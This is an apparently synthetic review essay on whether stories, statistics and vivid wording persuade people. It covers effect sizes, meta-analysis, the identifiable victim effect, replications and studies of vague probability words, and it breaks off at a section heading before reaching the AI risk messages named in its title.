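# Stories, statistics and vividness in persuasion, with the evidence on AI risk messages

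## What counts as a story, a statistic and a vivid message

Persuasion researchers have long asked whether an account of one person's experience persuades an audience more than figures about many people. They also ask whether lively, concrete wording persuades more than plain wording. Psychologists, communication scholars and marketing researchers have run experiments on both questions since the 1970s, mostly with messages about health, consumer products and charity, and lately with messages about the risks of artificial intelligence. Some of their results really do conflict, while others only seem to because researchers use one name for several different things.

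Statistical evidence supports a claim with a numerical summary of many cases, while narrative or anecdotal evidence supports it with an account of one or a few specific cases. Freling and colleagues (2014) make the same distinction. Wieluch and Praxmarer-Carus (2024), in *How the persuasiveness of statistical evidence compared to personal testimonials depends on...*, illustrate it with smoking. Their statistic is that tobacco causes 30% of American cancer deaths, and their narrative example is John, a 54-year-old long-term smoker who has lung cancer. They also list other names for narrative evidence, including "exemplars", "personal testimonials" and "identifiable lives". A story is an account of specific events happening to someone, whether true or invented.

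Vividness is a different property. The standard definition comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross, in their 1980 book *Human Inference*. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) quotes the definition, which has three parts: vivid information engages the emotions, is "concrete and imagery-provoking", and is close to the audience in time, space or sensory experience. Researchers compare a vivid message with a pallid one, which is abstract and plain. There is a vividness effect if the vivid version persuades more when the content is the same.

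Sherer and Rogers (1984), in *The Role of Vivid Information in Fear Appeals and Attitude Change*, varied the three parts of the definition separately in messages about problem drinking. They found that emotionally interesting material changed people's intentions, while concrete material was memorable and affected their beliefs. Two experiments on "vividness" may therefore have manipulated different things.

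### One claim in four forms

Take the claim that untreated high blood pressure can cause a stroke. A writer can support it with a figure or with a case, and can write either one plainly or vividly. (The figure and the patient here are fictitious.)

| | Statistic | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Pallid | Among adults with untreated high blood pressure, 8% had a stroke within ten years. | A man of 54 with untreated high blood pressure had a stroke, which impaired his speech and his right arm. |
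| Vivid | Picture the fifty people on your bus this morning, all with untreated high blood pressure. Within ten years four of them will have had a stroke: a face that droops at breakfast, an arm that will not lift a cup. | Martin, 54, never treated his high blood pressure. One Sunday he was buttering toast when the knife slid out of his hand. He tried to call his daughter in the next room, and no word came out. |

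Moving along a row changes the type of evidence but keeps the vividness roughly the same, while moving down a column changes only the vividness. People who say that stories beat numbers usually have in mind the diagonal comparison between Martin's story and the bare 8%, which changes both. If Martin's story is more persuasive, we can't tell whether that is because it is about one person or because it has vivid details like the toast.

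Baesler and Burgoon (1994) based an experiment on this grid in *The Temporal Effects of Story and Statistical Evidence on Belief Change*, with a vivid and a nonvivid version of both the story and the statistic. People tend to forget that a statistic can be vivid. Wieluch and Praxmarer-Carus treat statistics as the more abstract kind of evidence, but they concede in a footnote that readers may take a probability of 25% quite concretely, as one person in four.

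The grid separates vividness from content a little too neatly. The vivid versions above contain details that the pallid ones lack (the drooping face, the daughter), and a reader could treat those details as extra reasons to worry. Holding content strictly constant while changing vividness is hard, and most experiments only approximate it.

### Three comparisons that look alike

Some experiments compare vivid and pallid wording of the same content. In *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, Smith and Shaffer (2000) gave students health messages, one of which argued that alcohol slows reactions and so makes accidents more likely. The pallid version stated this without embellishment. One vivid version described "bloody, bone-crushing accidents", and another described reaction time slowing "to a snail's pace". Neither contained a case history or a new figure. The students then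 rated how vivid the message was. This was a manipulation check, which tests whether readers noticed the difference that the experimenter meant to create. They rated the vivid versions at about 8 on a nine-point scale and the pallid one at 6.4, so they did not find even the pallid message especially dull. Smith and Shaffer note that most earlier vividness studies had no such check.

Other experiments compare an anecdote with a statistic. Baesler (1997), in *Persuasive Effects of Story and Statistical Evidence*, wrote stories with a scene, characters, a plot and a resolution, and statistical messages with percentages and simple odds from large samples. He made both kinds moderately vivid, and readers' ratings of vividness did not differ between them, so this is a comparison along a row of the grid. But readers found the stories more personal and the statistics more scientific, so the messages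 differed in more than the type of evidence.

A further group of studies compares a narrative message with a non-narrative one, or with no narrative at all. A non-narrative message need not be statistical. Wieluch and Praxmarer-Carus point to an earlier experiment whose non-narrative message described the harmful effects of smoking in detail, which made it fairly concrete and not much like an aggregate figure. Slater and Rouner (1996), in *Value-Affirmative and Value-Protective Processing of Alcohol Education Messages...*, varied the presence of a statistic and of an anecdote independently, so they compared messages with an anecdote to messages without one.

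A result from one of these comparisons does not apply to the others. An experiment might show that Martin's story makes people more willing to have their blood pressure checked than no message does, but it would not show whether the figure of 8% works as well or better. If "bone-crushing" wording beats plain wording, writers have a reason to write vividly but not to drop the numbers, since they can make numbers vivid too. And if an anecdote beats a statistic when both are equally vivid, the cause must be something other than vividness.

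Reviews of the research sometimes combine these comparisons. Blondé and Girandola counted 12 ways of manipulating vividness in the experiments they pooled, including adding pictures, using concrete words, and comparing testimonials with statistics. They admit this is a problem because the manipulations rest on independent concepts that may work through different processes. An average across such different manipulations therefore measures something less specific than any single experiment does.

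### What a message can change

"Persuasion" also covers several outcomes. A belief is what someone thinks is true, for instance that untreated high blood pressure causes strokes. An attitude is an evaluation, such as seeing a blood pressure check as worthwhile or as a nuisance. An intention is a plan, such as to visit the pharmacy for a check this week, and behaviour is what the person actually does. A change in one doesn't always lead to a change in the next. For example, a smoker may fully believe the figures on lung cancer but have no plan to stop.

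Researchers measure belief, attitude and intention with questionnaires. Baesler measured belief as agreement with the message's main claim, on a nine-point scale. Blondé and Girandola define attitude as the evaluation of an object or a behaviour, and intention as how far a person intends to do what the message suggests. Where a study had no clear measure of attitude, they accepted related measures such as "judgment" or "agreement", although agreement with a claim is closer to belief. They did not include behaviour, which they name as a limitation.

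### How to read an effect size

The experiments that support causal claims use random assignment, meaning that chance decides which message each participant gets. The groups then differ, on average, only in what they read, so the message caused any later difference between them that is larger than chance would produce. Such an experiment supports conclusions about the particular messages it tested, but it doesn't show that every story would have the same effect.

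Studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results into a common unit such as Cohen's d. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread. In Baesler's experiment, readers of a statistical message about crime had an average belief score of 7.44 afterwards, and readers of the story version had 6.99. The standard deviation was 1.01 in both groups. Dividing the difference of 0.45 by 1.01 gives a d of about 0.45 in favour of the statistic.

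That figure is an estimate from about fifty readers per group, and a different sample would have given a different figure. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.05 to 0.84, or from almost no effect to a large one. Baesler also tested two other topics and found no reliable advantage for either kind of evidence across all three, so a result from a single message on a single topic can easily mislead.

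Some reviews report r instead of d. The statistic r is a correlation, here between which message people received and how they scored afterwards, and it runs from −1 to 1. With groups of equal size the conversion is

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

If a review reports r = 0.101 in favour of one kind of message, then d = 0.202 / 0.995, or about 0.20. As a rule of thumb, the statistician Jacob Cohen called a d of 0.20 small, 0.50 medium and 0.80 large. Kim and colleagues (2022) recount that he offered these labels because he saw that people might struggle to interpret d, and that he also suggested turning it into a probability.

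McGraw and Wong (1992), in *The Common Language Effect Size Statistic*, proposed such a measure, the chance that a random member of one group scores above a random member of the other. In their example, a randomly chosen young American man is taller than a randomly chosen young woman 92% of the time. For d = 0.20, a random reader of the stronger message will score above a random reader of the weaker one about 56% of the time, if scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread. Two equally good messages would give 50%. The 56% figure does not mean that the stronger message persuaded 56% of its readers. On a nine-point scale with a standard deviation of 2, the gap between the averages would be 0.4 of a point. A gap of that size may matter to a campaign that reaches millions, but nobody could use it to predict how a given person will respond.

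### How to read a meta-analysis

A meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the standard handbook for reviews of medical research, describes two stages. Reviewers first express every study's result in the same unit, such as d. They then average the results, usually weighting each by 1 divided by the square of its standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in its estimate), so that larger and more precise studies count for more.

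The simplest form of pooling assumes that every study estimates the same true effect, which is hard to believe when the experiments range from soap advertisements to cancer warnings. Random-effects pooling assumes instead that the true effect differs from study to study, and it estimates the average of those effects. It adds the variance between studies, τ², to each study's own variance before computing the weights. This usually widens the confidence interval. Cochrane (2022), the medical-review network behind the handbook, teaches that it also gives small studies more relative weight.

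Random-effects pooling can change the weights a lot. Blondé and Girandola's pool includes an experiment with 445 participants (d = 0.26) and one with 30 participants (d = 1.35). With simple weights, the larger study counts 16 times as much as the smaller. Under random effects, with the τ² of roughly 0.10 that their data imply, it counts a little over twice as much. If small studies tend to report big effects, random-effects pooling therefore gives a higher average than simple weights would.

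Heterogeneity is the variation among study results beyond what chance would produce. It is usually measured by I², the percentage of observed variation that reflects real differences between studies. The formula is (Q − k + 1) / Q, where k is the number of studies and Q is a measure of the total scatter of their results around the average. For the 37 results on attitudes in Blondé and Girandola, Q is 138.64, which gives an I² of 74%. Under the rough guide in Cochrane's training, values from 50% to 90% may represent substantial heterogeneity.

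I² is a proportion, so it doesn't show how far apart the effects lie. A prediction interval estimates the range in which the true effect of a new, similar study would probably fall. Blondé and Girandola's average effect for attitudes is d = 0.31, with a confidence interval of 0.18 to 0.43, but the standard errors in their table imply a 95% prediction interval of roughly −0.4 to 1.0. Vivid wording can therefore backfire in a fair number of settings even when its average effect is positive.

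Publication bias arises when journals and authors publish striking results and leave null results unpublished, which makes the average published effect too high. Reviewers look for it with a funnel plot, a graph of effect size against precision. Small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average, and a thin side suggests bias. Blondé and Girandola's plots were lopsided, but a formal test of the asymmetry fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07 for attitudes, 0.09 for intentions), and they judged bias unlikely. That judgment was generous, because such a test can easily miss a real bias when there are few studies. They also excluded studies that reported a non-significant result without the averages and standard deviations behind it. Such results tend to lie near zero, so leaving them out would tend to raise the average even without publication bias.

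## The case that vivid cases outweigh numbers

Nisbett and Ross made the best-known argument for the power of vivid information. In a line of *Human Inference* that Smith and Shaffer quote, they wrote that people's inferences and behaviour are "more influenced by vivid, concrete information than by pallid and abstract propositions". Their claim covers judgment in general, and persuasion is one application. They argued that people give vivid information more weight even when its vividness has nothing to do with the quality of the evidence, so a colleague's complaint about her new car can count for more than a survey of a thousand owners.

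The argument requires only that several ordinary mental processes all favour the vivid item, even when people understand the numbers. Each process might have a small effect, but the effects could add up. Someone may understand the survey, agree that it is better evidence than the complaint, and still buy a different car.

### Why a vivid case might count for more

Concrete, emotionally interesting material tends to attract attention, which a message needs in order to persuade. Readers may also elaborate on such material, which means thinking beyond what the words state. Someone reading about Martin, the man in the earlier example who had a stroke while buttering toast, may picture her own father at the breakfast table. The figure of 8% gives her less to picture. Nisbett and Ross also expected people to go back over vivid material more often afterwards, which would strengthen their memory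 of it.

Memory matters here because of the availability heuristic, the shortcut of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. For instance, someone might estimate the divorce rate in their town by recalling divorces among people they know. The shortcut often works, since common events tend to be easier to remember, but it fails when an event is memorable for another reason. If Martin's story comes to mind more easily than the 8%, the reader may overestimate the risk of a stroke. This account implies that vividness should matter more after a delay, once people have forgotten the duller material.

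Nisbett and Ross's definition of vividness includes feeling. Pity or fear can lead someone to act without changing their estimate of any probability, so a vivid case might affect intentions and behaviour even when it doesn't change beliefs.

People also reason badly from single cases, which is a separate problem from attention or feeling. Suppose 100 students rate a course and their average is 4.0 out of 5. Another student then gives it a 1. The new average is (100 × 4.0 + 1) / 101, or 3.97, so a listener who combined all the ratings correctly would barely change her mind. A listener who gave this one student as much weight as the whole survey would arrive at 2.5. Nisbett and Ross thought that people often lean towards the second answer. They saw this as part of a wider neglect of base rates, which are the shares of all cases that have some feature, such as the share of past students who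 liked the course. But Nisbett and other colleagues later showed that people do apply ideas such as sample size to some kinds of problems.

One prediction from this list has done badly. If mental pictures give vivid information its force, it should most influence people who form strong mental pictures. *Beyond the Obvious* (Pham, Meyvis and Zhou, 2000) reports four studies that tested this. In one, 83 Belgian undergraduates imagined that they had won a holiday and could swap it for a cruise. They read a brief description of their own prize and a long first-person testimonial about the cruise. Students who read a glowing testimonial rated their own prize as less attractive than students who read a lukewarm one (4.90 against 5.46), while the nature of their own prize did not affect how they rated the cruise. But across the four studies, people with vivid imagery often relied less on the vivid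 information than other people did, and more on the less obvious information. Vivid information may well carry extra weight, but a strong visual imagination doesn't seem to be the reason.

### The experiments of 1977 to 1980

*The Differential Impact of Abstract vs. Concrete Information on Decisions* (Borgida and Nisbett, 1977) describes an experiment on how psychology students at the University of Michigan chose future courses. One group read average ratings, on a five-point scale, from nearly everyone who had taken each course the previous term. Another group attended a panel where a few older students rated the courses aloud and commented briefly. All the students then said which courses they planned to take. The panel influenced their choices considerably more than the averages did, although the averages summarised far more opinions.

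The panel and the averages differed in much more than vividness, and this is the main objection to the early evidence as a whole. The older students gave reasons for their ratings, which the averages didn't include. The listeners could also see who was speaking and judge whether that person had tastes like their own, and they may have found it harder to disregard someone they had met. A sensible student might give the comments extra weight for some of these reasons. The experiment is good evidence that a short panel can influence students more than a table of ratings, which is useful to anyone who advises students, but it can't show that vividness made the difference.

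Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett (1980), in *Insensitivity to Sample Bias*, avoided this problem by keeping the case the same and changing only what readers knew about how typical it was. The case was a woman who had lived on welfare for many years. According to Changing Minds' *Biased sampling*, a short web summary of the study, the experimenters told some readers that she was typical of people on welfare, told others that she was atypical, and told a third group neither. The atypical version gave an average stay on welfare of two years for people of her age, with 90% leaving within four years, while the typical version gave an average of 15 years.

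People who read the article viewed welfare recipients in general more harshly than people who hadn't. Telling readers that the woman it described was atypical made little difference. Hamill and colleagues found much the same in a second experiment, which used a filmed interview with a prison guard who came across as either humane or brutal. Viewers generalised from him to other guards, even when the experimenters had told them that he was unusual.

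The objection about information, source and personal contact doesn't apply to this comparison, because everyone read about the same woman in the same article. Among the early experiments, this one gives the best support for the idea that people infer too much from a single case. But the article had no pallid version, so the experiment did not test vividness, and a dull case history might have worked just as well. That support also depends on finding no clear difference between readers who had the warning and those who didn't. An experiment can miss a modest difference by chance, so some readers may have partly corrected their judgments without the results showing it.

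Reyes, Thompson and Bower (1980), in *Judgmental Biases Resulting From Differing Availabilities of Arguments*, came closest to varying vividness alone. Participants acted as jurors and read evidence from both sides in a drunk-driving case. In the pallid version of one prosecution argument, the defendant staggered against a table as he left a party and knocked a bowl to the floor. In the vivid version, the bowl was full of guacamole, which splattered over a white carpet. Some participants read vivid prosecution evidence and pallid defence evidence, and others read the reverse. They judged the man's guilt immediately and again 48 hours later. Vividness made no reliable difference to the first judgment, but in the second, participants who had read the vivid prosecution evidence were more inclined to think him guilty than those who had read the vivid defence evidence.

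The availability heuristic predicts this pattern. Immediately after reading, people could remember most of the evidence on both sides, but two days later they mostly remembered the vivid parts. Both versions were written and made the same point, so differences in source or personal contact can't explain the result. Differences in information probably can't either, because guacamole on a carpet has no bearing on whether a man is drunk, though a careful reader might infer that he stumbled harder.

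The weak point in Reyes and colleagues' experiment is that vividness had no immediate effect. If they had asked for a verdict only once, straight after the reading, the result would have counted against vividness. Pham and colleagues still cite the experiment, along with Borgida and Nisbett's, as showing that vivid information carries disproportionate weight, although a 1982 review had already disputed that vividness has any general effect.

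### One victim against many

In charitable giving, the argument rests on the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more help to a specific person than to anonymous or statistical victims. The economist Thomas Schelling drew attention to the difference in 1968. The standard example is "Baby Jessica", a toddler who fell into a well in Texas in 1987. The public sent more than $700,000 for her. The outcome studied is behaviour, and a donor may give more to one child without believing anything new about how many children need help. This research therefore bears more on what moves people to act than on what convinces them.

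Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) ran the best-known experiments, reported in *Sympathy and callousness*. In the first, they paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave each a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. One letter contained figures about food shortages, such as three million children affected in Malawi and a 42% fall in Zambia's maize production. The other had a photograph and a short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali. People gave an average of $2.83 after reading about Rokia and $1.17 after reading the figures. The effect is large by Cohen's labels (d of roughly 0.9).

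Half of the participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. They gave an average of $1.36 to Rokia and $1.26 to statistical victims, the latter about the same as without the lesson. The lesson made giving more consistent by reducing gifts to Rokia. In a second study with 99 people, Small and colleagues gave everyone such a lesson but varied its wording, to check whether participants had heard "people give more to individuals" as "people give too much". The wording made no reliable difference, and all four groups gave between $1.00 and $1.43. In a third study, with 159 people, participants again gave more after reading about Rokia ($2.38) than after reading the figures ($1.14), and adding the figures to Rokia's letter lowered donations.

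Small and colleagues expected sympathy to explain the gap in donations, but their direct evidence for this is weak. In the first study, people who read about Rokia did not report feeling reliably more upset, sympathetic or touched than people who read the figures. Feelings and donations were more strongly correlated among those who read about Rokia without the lesson (0.55) than in the other three groups (0.33 to 0.39), but with about thirty people in each group, a difference that size could easily be due to chance.

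The two letters also gave readers different information. Rokia's letter promised that any donation would go to her and improve her life. The other letter listed crises in four countries without saying what a donation would do about them. Someone with five dollars to give might reasonably prefer to help Rokia, even if her letter were plainly worded.

Small and colleagues recognised the related worry that a small gift to millions of people feels like a drop in the bucket. Their fourth study, with 165 people, tried to get round it by changing how people were thinking before they saw a letter. Some participants did arithmetic problems. Others answered questions about their feelings, for example what they felt on hearing the word "baby". These were the average donations:

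| Task before the letter | Letter about Rokia | Letter with figures |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about feelings | $2.34 | $1.45 |
| Arithmetic | $1.19 | $1.54 |

The letters differed in the same way for both groups, so their content alone can't explain why Rokia lost her advantage after the arithmetic. This is better evidence for the role of feeling than the self-reports are. But it comes from one modest experiment with a priming task, and many priming results from that period have failed to replicate.

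Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, tested four possible causes of the effect, including vividness. They found support for only one, the proportion of the affected group that could be helped. Ten deaths in a village of 200 seem worse than ten deaths in a country of many millions. By the same reasoning, rescuing Baby Jessica meant saving one victim out of one.

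Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, doubted that this was a full explanation and tested identification without any personal details. In a laboratory game, participants who had kept their money could share it with others who had lost theirs. They knew the recipient only by a number, which the experimenters either had already drawn or were about to draw. In a field experiment, people could donate towards a house for a needy family through the charity Habitat for Humanity. The request said either that the family "has been selected" or that it "will be selected", and donors did not learn which family it was in either case. In both experiments, people gave more when the recipient had already been chosen.

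The objection about information applies less to these two experiments than to anything else in this literature, because the two requests were almost identical. But a person known only by a number is hardly vivid. The results suggest that people care more about someone who has already been chosen as the recipient, and they are not evidence that photographs, names or touching details help.

### What later tests found

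Lee and Feeley (2016) pooled 41 comparisons from 13 articles on the identifiable victim effect. They left out Small and Loewenstein's 2003 experiments because the recipients did not meet their definition of a victim. The average effect was r = 0.05, with a confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.10. This equals a d of about 0.10, so a random reader of an appeal with an identified victim would be more helpful than a random reader of an appeal without one only about 53% of the time.

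The average effect was r = 0.10 when appeals identified a single victim and −0.09 when they identified a group, so names and faces may not help an appeal on behalf of several people, and may even harm it. Appeals with photographs had an average effect of 0.07, against 0.01 for those without, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

In Lee and Feeley's studies, the identified victim's average advantage was 0.13 when the comparison was a single unidentified person and 0.01 when it was a group of unidentified people, as in the letter with figures. The group comparison is more relevant to the dispute between stories and statistics. The difference between the two averages just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). Even so, an average of 0.01 gives little support to the idea that an appeal about a named child generally raises more than one that gives figures.

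Another meta-analysis, *Helping one or helping many?*, gives more support to appeals about one person. Across 95 samples and 13,259 people, help tended to fall as the number of victims rose. But it compared one victim with several, and an appeal can describe each of several victims by name. People might help one named child more than eight named children for reasons unrelated to statistics.

Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) then repeated the Rokia experiment in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* and found no support for the effect. The *Sympathy and callousness* entry in FORRT's public register of replications lists the outcome as failed and gives a partial eta squared of 0.000, with a confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.003. Partial eta squared is roughly the share of the variation in donations that the type of victim accounts for. It was 0.06 in the original first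 study, twenty times the upper end of the new interval.

That upper end corresponds to a d of about 0.11. The replication therefore rules out anything close to the original gap between Rokia and the figures, but it doesn't contradict Lee and Feeley's tiny average. Maier and colleagues asked people what they would donate, whereas Small and colleagues gave people real dollars and let them keep what they didn't donate. Lee and Feeley found an average of r = 0.08 in studies that counted actual money, so an experiment with real donations might still find a small effect.

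Majumder, Tai and colleagues repeated another influential experiment in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (2024). The psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov had reported in 2005 that a single child with a name and a face caused more distress and attracted more donations than an unidentified child or a group of children. Majumder and colleagues failed to reproduce the effect with 2,003 American participants recruited online. Gilad Feldman worked on both replications, so a test by another group, using real money, would still be useful.

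## The case that there is no general vividness effect

Two years after *Human Inference* made the case for a vividness effect, the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the existing experiments in *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (1982). They concluded that the effect, as researchers had so far studied it, was "weak if existent at all" (quoted by Blondé and Girandola).

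The researchers doubted that there is a general vividness effect, meaning that making a message more vivid makes it more persuasive as a rule, whatever the topic or audience. They did not claim that a vivid message never beats a dull one. A health charity can simply liven up all its leaflets if the effect is general, but otherwise it has to test each one, because some of the livelier versions may do no good or even do harm.

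### The 1982 review

Taylor and Thompson sorted the experiments by how the researchers had made information vivid. Some researchers compared concrete, colourful language with abstract or dry language. Others added pictures to a text, or showed a message on video instead of printing it. Still others compared direct experience with second-hand information, or case histories with statistics.

Colourful language generally changed attitudes no more than dry language did, and pictures usually made little difference. Video helped only sometimes, and direct experience had no consistent advantage. The exception was case histories, which tended to influence people more than statistics did.

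Video is a poor test of vividness, and Smith and Shaffer single out comparisons of audiovisual and printed messages as questionable. Viewers can see the speaker's face and hear the voice, but can't easily go back over a difficult point. A video may therefore persuade more than print because the speaker is charming, or less because viewers couldn't follow the argument.

A much larger recent experiment also found no clear advantage for video. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, asked 1,500 people to estimate how favourably analysts had rated hypothetical companies. Participants saw one analyst's recommendation, either alone or with a short story supporting it, half of them on video and half in text. For some companies, they later learned that the recommendation was about a different company, so they should have ignored it. Recommendations with stories still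 shifted their estimates, by 5.2 percentage points on video and 3.3 in text. Musolff and colleagues subtracted the effect of the recommendation alone and estimated the stories' extra effect at 3.5 points on video and 2.4 in text, a difference that was not statistically significant.

In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the stories with more neutral ones, and the extra effect disappeared. This suggests that the stories' favourable or unfavourable slant mattered more than the story format. But the result applies only to information people knew was irrelevant, and slant may matter less when people have good reason to believe what they read.

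### Why case histories looked like an exception

The advantage of case histories isn't good evidence for vividness, though it seems to support Nisbett and Ross. A case history and a statistic differ in content as well as style, so people may neglect the statistic for reasons other than dullness. For instance, a patient may understand the 8% risk of a stroke but not know how to apply the figure to herself, and more colourful writing would not help her do so.

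Most of the evidence that case histories often outweigh statistics came from comparing vivid cases with bare figures, which differ in both type of evidence and vividness. Taylor and Thompson could therefore accept the finding and still doubt that vividness caused it.

### Why experiments might miss a real effect

Taylor and Thompson attributed much of the inconsistency to the many imprecise ways researchers had manipulated vividness. They also suggested that laboratories might remove the conditions under which vividness works. Participants in an experiment usually receive one message, have nothing else to look at, and know they are supposed to read it. A leaflet in a waiting room competes for attention with a television, a phone and other people's conversations. People there might be more likely to read a vivid leaflet than a dull one, yet find it no more convincing once they have read it.

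Suppose that 100 people pass a vivid poster and 100 pass a dull one. Forty read the vivid poster and 20 read the dull one, and each poster convinces one in ten of its readers. The vivid poster then convinces four people and the dull one two. An experiment that made everyone read both posters would correctly find them equally persuasive to readers, but the result would mislead a campaign because it leaves out how many people choose to read each poster.

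Frey and Eagly (1993), in *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages*, found that vivid messages persuaded less than pallid ones when people were free to ignore them. This was a direct test of the plausible idea that vividness helps when messages compete for attention. Vividness could still help on a crowded noticeboard, where a dull poster may get no readers at all, but we can't assume that competition for attention makes vivid messages more persuasive.

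In *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, Kisielius and Sternthal (1986) proposed another reason for the frequent null results. In their account, the effect of vividness depends on whether the information that comes to mind is favourable or unfavourable to the message. A vivid description of a new car might make one reader think of open roads and another of repair bills. If the two kinds of thought balance out, attitudes won't change on average. Experiments in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* (1984) supported this account.

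If Taylor and Thompson's point about attention is right, the effect may be common outside the laboratory, and researchers have looked for it in the wrong setting. If Kisielius and Sternthal are right, there is no general effect, because vividness can shift attitudes in either direction.

### The illusion of persuasion

Taylor and Thompson, with Rebecca Collins and Joanne Wood, examined why nearly everyone believed in the effect when the evidence for it was so weak. In the two experiments reported in *The Vividness Effect* (1988), they measured how persuasive people judged a message to be and, separately, whether it changed people's own attitudes. According to Blondé and Girandola's summary, people rated vivid messages as more persuasive than pallid ones, but vivid messages didn't change attitudes more. Collins and colleagues suggested that the vividness effect might be an illusion.

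Even if vividness doesn't generally make messages more persuasive, people could easily believe that it does. They notice, enjoy and talk about vivid messages, and may take this as a sign that the messages work. They can't check this against their own experience, because someone who has read the vivid version can't find out what they would have thought after reading only the dull one.

Communicators have the same problem. Suppose a clinic shows patients two draft leaflets, one with the story of Martin's stroke at the breakfast table and one with only the 8% figure, and asks which is more persuasive. Most choose the story, so the clinic prints it. Many patients then book blood pressure checks, and the staff conclude that the story worked. They never learn how many would have booked after reading the figure alone. If bookings had been low, the staff could have blamed the weather or the opening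 hours. Asking people which leaflet is more persuasive would therefore tend to favour vivid drafts, whether or not those drafts change anyone's mind.

The evidence that the vividness effect is an illusion has two weaknesses. Collins and colleagues showed that people can rate a message as more persuasive without any detectable change in their own attitudes, but failing to detect a change does not show that there was none. Ratings of a message are also more sensitive than measures of attitude. Readers respond directly to the wording when they rate it, whereas their attitudes to, say, drinking also reflect their families, habits and previous opinions. This variation makes a small change in attitude harder to detect than a change in ratings, even with the same number of participants.

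People can also underestimate a message's influence on them. In Musolff and colleagues' experiments, about a third of the lingering effect of the irrelevant stories appeared among people who said that the stories hadn't influenced them. Readers may therefore overestimate the effect of vivid messages in general and still miss a small effect on themselves, so their reports are poor evidence of how much influence a message had.

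### When memory and judgment come apart

Nisbett and Ross expected vivid information to influence people partly because it would be easier to remember. Jonathan Shedler and Melvin Manis tested this explanation in *Can the Availability Heuristic Explain Vividness Effects?* (1986). Participants read arguments for and against a mother's fitness to keep custody of her son. The vivid arguments included irrelevant details. For example, an argument that she made sure he brushed his teeth might mention that his toothbrush looked like Darth Vader.

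In Shedler and Manis's study, vividness affected both which arguments people remembered and the judgments they made. This fits the availability heuristic, but memory and judgment can change together without one causing the other. If vividness changed judgments through memory, people who remembered more of the vivid arguments should also have shifted their judgments more. Shedler and Manis checked this with causal modelling, a statistical method for estimating whether one measured change accounts for another. According to Blondé and Girandola, memory did not account for the effect of vividness on judgment.

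This experiment only partly supports the case against vividness. It undermines a popular explanation of the vividness effect, but the effect still appeared, so Pham and colleagues are right to count it as evidence for the effect. The finding about memory is less secure than the finding about judgment. Shedler and Manis controlled which arguments were vivid but not what each person remembered, so the memory analysis rests on correlations. A recall test is also only a rough measure of what comes to mind when someone makes a decision.

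Still, Collins and colleagues' work also suggests that vividness has no general effect on persuasion. Smith and Shaffer cite it as evidence that people remember vivid messages better, but those messages did not change attitudes more. A charity that judges its campaigns by how many people recall them may therefore choose the wrong one.

### What communicators choose when they want to persuade

*Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* describes the belief that vivid messages are more persuasive as common among marketing practitioners, and a later dissertation, *The Persuasion Effects and Mechanisms of Vivid Imagery Inducing Strategies*, calls it long held. But people's choices when money is at stake may be more revealing than their stated beliefs.

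Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, ran two experiments on how people choose to communicate probabilities. The first paired 500 senders with 500 receivers, all adults in the United States. Each sender learned the chance of drawing a red ball from a box, which the receiver had to guess. Senders wrote a precise percentage, chose a word such as "probable" from a list of 13, and then said which of the two they would rather send. They were sometimes more likely to earn a bonus if the receiver guessed accurately, sometimes if the receiver guessed high, and sometimes if the receiver guessed low. Another group chose between a precise percentage and a ten-point range, such as "between 55 and 65 percent".

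In the second experiment, 145 academic researchers described the results of real policy studies to 66 government policymakers. The researchers were rewarded either when the policymakers' guesses were accurate or when they were high. The table shows how often senders preferred the less precise version.

| Sender's choice | Accurate guess rewarded | High guess rewarded | Low guess rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
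| General public: words over a number | 14% | 35% | 40% |
| General public: a range over a number | 22% | 51% | 54% |
| Academics: words over a number | 13% | 41% | Not tested |

Thaler and colleagues attribute this to the room words give senders to exaggerate without a clear falsehood, not to experts' trust in lively language. If the true chance is 57%, a sender who writes "66%" has told a lie, but one who writes "probable" can claim to have told the truth. The results for ranges support this explanation. Senders with a reason to persuade turned to ranges just as strongly as to words, even though "between 55 and 65 percent" is no more vivid than "57 percent".

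The content of the messages fits too. When senders in the first experiment wanted a high guess, 49% of their verbal messages overstated the truth by more than three points, compared with 26% of their numerical ones. When the academics had a reason to persuade, their numbers were on average 13% larger, while their words implied effects 49% larger. They also used words like "considerable" and "substantial" more often, and words like "small" and "modest" less often. The words "considerable" and "probable" give a reader little to picture.

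Asked about communication in the real world, 87% of senders said they would choose words over precise numbers to make it easier to withhold information, and 58% to make it easier to persuade someone that a likelihood was higher than it was. Musolff and colleagues cite the study as showing that communicators anticipate the different effects of stories and statistics. That goes further than the experiments do, because no sender told a story. The experiments show that people who want to persuade often avoid precise numbers, but they don't show that these people expect vivid cases to work better.

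The tactic influenced receivers. In the first experiment, their guesses were 22.7 points higher when the sender wanted a high guess than when the sender wanted a low one. Their average error in these conditions was 26.1 points after a verbal message and 12.9 after a numerical one. Policymakers' estimates were also about 22% higher when the researcher had a reason to persuade. They also tended to be higher after words than after numbers, but with only 57 responses, that difference could easily be due to chance. A vague message can thus persuade because it is imprecise, which is almost the opposite of what Nisbett and Ross meant by concrete information.

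### How much the null results prove

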